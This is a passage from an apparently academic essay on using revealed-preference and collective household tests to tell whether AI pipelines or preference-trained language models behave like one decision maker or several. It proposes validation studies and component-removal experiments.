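To test for calculation errors, the experimenter should also give each component the extra reasoning time when it works alone. Otherwise, the pipeline could improve because the agents calculated better or because they negotiated differently. Ajayi and colleagues found gains in single models, which can't have come from negotiation. Andrews cites similar evidence from a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues, in which models that used more reasoning tokens followed the axioms of expected utility more closely.

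The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is a single decision maker with more than one preference ranking. Kalai and colleagues discuss a well-known example of a diner who prefers chicken to steak, but orders steak when frog's legs are also on the menu. The diner may take the frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen. Explaining these choices takes two rankings, even though one person made them. If a planner working alone switches between two rankings in the same way, it could produce the pipeline's contradictions without a reviewer that has different preferences.

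Passing all these checks only rules out other explanations. Evidence for a collective account would be stronger if the contradictions appeared when the experimenter shifted influence between components and disappeared when the experimenter held that influence fixed.

### Whether the test is a category mistake

A critic could object that a test designed for families makes no sense for experts and reward functions, because they have no preferences. An expert that closes brackets doesn't want anything, and a reward function is just a formula, so neither experts nor reward functions can reach an efficient compromise as family members can.

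Similar doubts apply to whole language models. Andrews notes that some researchers dispute whether rational choice theory is an appropriate basis for describing these models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* recommends using revealed preference tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function in the sense of welfare economics. It adds that the classical theory assumes one agent and explicit budgets, whereas tests of language models replace the budget with a prompt and the bundle with generated text.

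The usual reply is that revealed preference models describe behaviour, not inner states. If two utility functions and a changing weight predict a system's purchases better than one function does, they are a useful description even if nothing in the system wants anything.

This reply seems right, but accepting it concedes a lot. When a couple wastes money, at least one of them loses something they care about. When a policy trades off two rewards inefficiently, another feasible output would have scored higher on both. That may matter to the developers, but it doesn't harm the reward functions, which have no interests.

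Accepting this reply also means dropping the claim that a good fit shows how the system works. The analyst needs separate evidence about a particular agent or reward to connect a fitted utility function to it. A reward function's scores can provide that evidence, but an individual expert has no ranking of bundles to check, so the objection remains much stronger for experts.

Finally, if the model is only a description, it should still predict new choices. Ajayi and colleagues observe that philosophers often give such representations little weight, because it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They argue that the important question is whether the preferences extend to new cases, so they fit their model to 80% of the pairs and test its predictions on the other 20%. An experimenter could do the same with price lists, testing whether a two-member model predicts the remaining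 purchases better than a single utility function with random errors.

### Policies trained on preferences that can cycle

Some training methods don't assume a utility function. *Direct Nash Optimization*, for example, starts from a preference function, which gives the probability that one output would beat another in a comparison. It aims for a policy whose outputs win at least half the time against those of any other policy.

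Suppose the preferences come from three equal groups of people with the rankings from the earlier example of circular majorities: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. With all three outputs available, the ideal policy chooses each one a third of the time. With only two available, it always chooses the one most people prefer, so it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

These choices fail any test for a single ranking, although the training did what its developers intended. Two rankings, A > B > C and C > A > B, are enough to explain all three choices, so an analyst could conclude that there were two members when one policy had learned from three groups.

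In March 2026, the survey found no study that had applied GARP to policies trained with such relaxed objectives, and the gap still seems to be open. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, applied a practical version of Direct Nash Optimization to two small models. GPT-4o compared the models' answers with its own. The win rate, corrected for length, rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. These win rates measure the quality of the answers, not whether the models choose consistently from different budgets.

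This practical version may also be unsuitable for testing the effect of cyclic preferences. Tsai and colleagues had a model give each candidate answer a numerical rating, then used the ratings to form training pairs. One set of ratings can't put A above B, B above C and C above A. If the trained policy satisfied GARP, that might be because the ratings had already removed the cycles. An experimenter would need to train another policy on direct comparisons between pairs of answers.

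*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tests fine-tuned models for transitivity, but their training target is a single known utility function, so they are more useful as components for a validation study.

### Testing the method on systems with known members

An experimenter could build systems whose members are already known and measure how often the household test gives the wrong answer about them. The following study is a proposal.

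The first components could be ordinary programs that maximise known utility functions. The experimenter could then replace them with language models fine-tuned towards the same functions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* shows that this can work in a simple setting. It fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B towards two attitudes to risk, using the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ here is an investment's expected return in percent, σ is its standard deviation, and β measures dislike of risk. The targets for β were 0.0001 and 0.0045. On menus the models hadn't seen in training, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.004560. With the lower target, a return of 18% with a standard deviation of 55% is better than a return of 8% with a standard deviation of 10%. With the higher target, it is worse.

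Fine-tuning also made the models less sensitive to labels. On a scale where 1 means a model treats two identical options equally, the score rose from 0.836 to about 0.99. But these models chose between investments by naming a letter. For a household test, the experimenter would have to train them to divide budgets among at least three goods, and then check that each model satisfies GARP on its own.

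The study would include several kinds of system.

| System | Correct result | Error to count |
|---|---|---|
| Two members with widely varying weights | Fails unitary, passes collective | Passes the unitary test, or fails the collective test |
| Two members with fixed weights | Passes both | Fails the unitary test |
| One model with matched noise | Consistent after allowing for noise | The analyst reports two members |
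| One model with changing tastes | Fails unitary, passes collective | The analyst attributes the result to two components |
| Two members who waste credits | Fails collective | Passes the collective test |

To match the noise, the experimenter repeats each price list while holding the composite's weights fixed, and measures how much its purchases vary. The experimenter then adds random errors to the single model's purchases until they vary as much. The study should also report how often the collective test is inconclusive and how often the analyst matches a fitted member to the wrong component.

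The unitary test detects a change in the weights only if the change is large. The earlier planner and reviewer have taste shares of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) for search, code runs and checks. Suppose the planner's weight is m when search is expensive and 1 − m when checks are expensive. If the expensive resource costs four times as much as the others, the two purchases violate GARP only when m is above 0.92. If it costs twice as much, the threshold is 0.73. The experimenter could try several values of m to measure how much the influence must change for the test to detect it when the components are real language models.

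Before collecting data, the experimenter should fix the number of members, the components they represent and the treatment of each good. If an analyst tries ten different combinations of these choices, and each has an independent 10% chance of fitting by luck, the chance that at least one fits is 65%. Someone who doesn't know which system produced each record should do the analysis.

Showing that an error is rare requires testing many systems. If the analyst never reports two members in 300 independent runs with a single noisy model, the experimenter can be about 95% confident that the true rate of this error is below 1%.

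### Removing or replacing a component

After fitting a collective model, the experimenter can change the system and check the model's predictions. This can separate explanations that fit the original purchases equally well. For example, with equal weights, a budget of 100 and prices of 1, the same planner and reviewer buy exactly what a pair with taste shares of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) would buy. The two explanations predict different purchases if the experimenter removes the reviewer or replaces it with a coder whose taste shares are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2).

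| Change to the pipeline | Prediction with the first pair of tastes | Prediction with the second pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | (35,30,35) | (35,30,35) |
| Remove the reviewer | (60,30,10) | (50,40,10) |
| Replace the reviewer with the coder | (40,45,15) | (35,50,15) |

If the pipeline still buys (35,30,35) without the reviewer, the reviewer probably had no influence on the purchase, and both two-member explanations are wrong. The planner may have produced the earlier contradictions by itself.

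The prediction for replacement assumes that the coder has as much influence as the reviewer had. The prediction for removal doesn't need this assumption, but the planner may also lose information that the reviewer provided. To prevent this, the experimenter can substitute a simple program that passes on the same facts and makes no recommendations. With reward sources, removal means training several new policies without one of the rewards.

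The exact predictions in the table come from assuming logarithmic utilities. Without an assumed formula for utility, many pairs of utility functions fit the same record, so the model predicts a range of purchases. The experimenter should state that range before removing anything and report what share of the affordable bundles it covers. If the share is 90%, a correct prediction is very weak evidence for the model.
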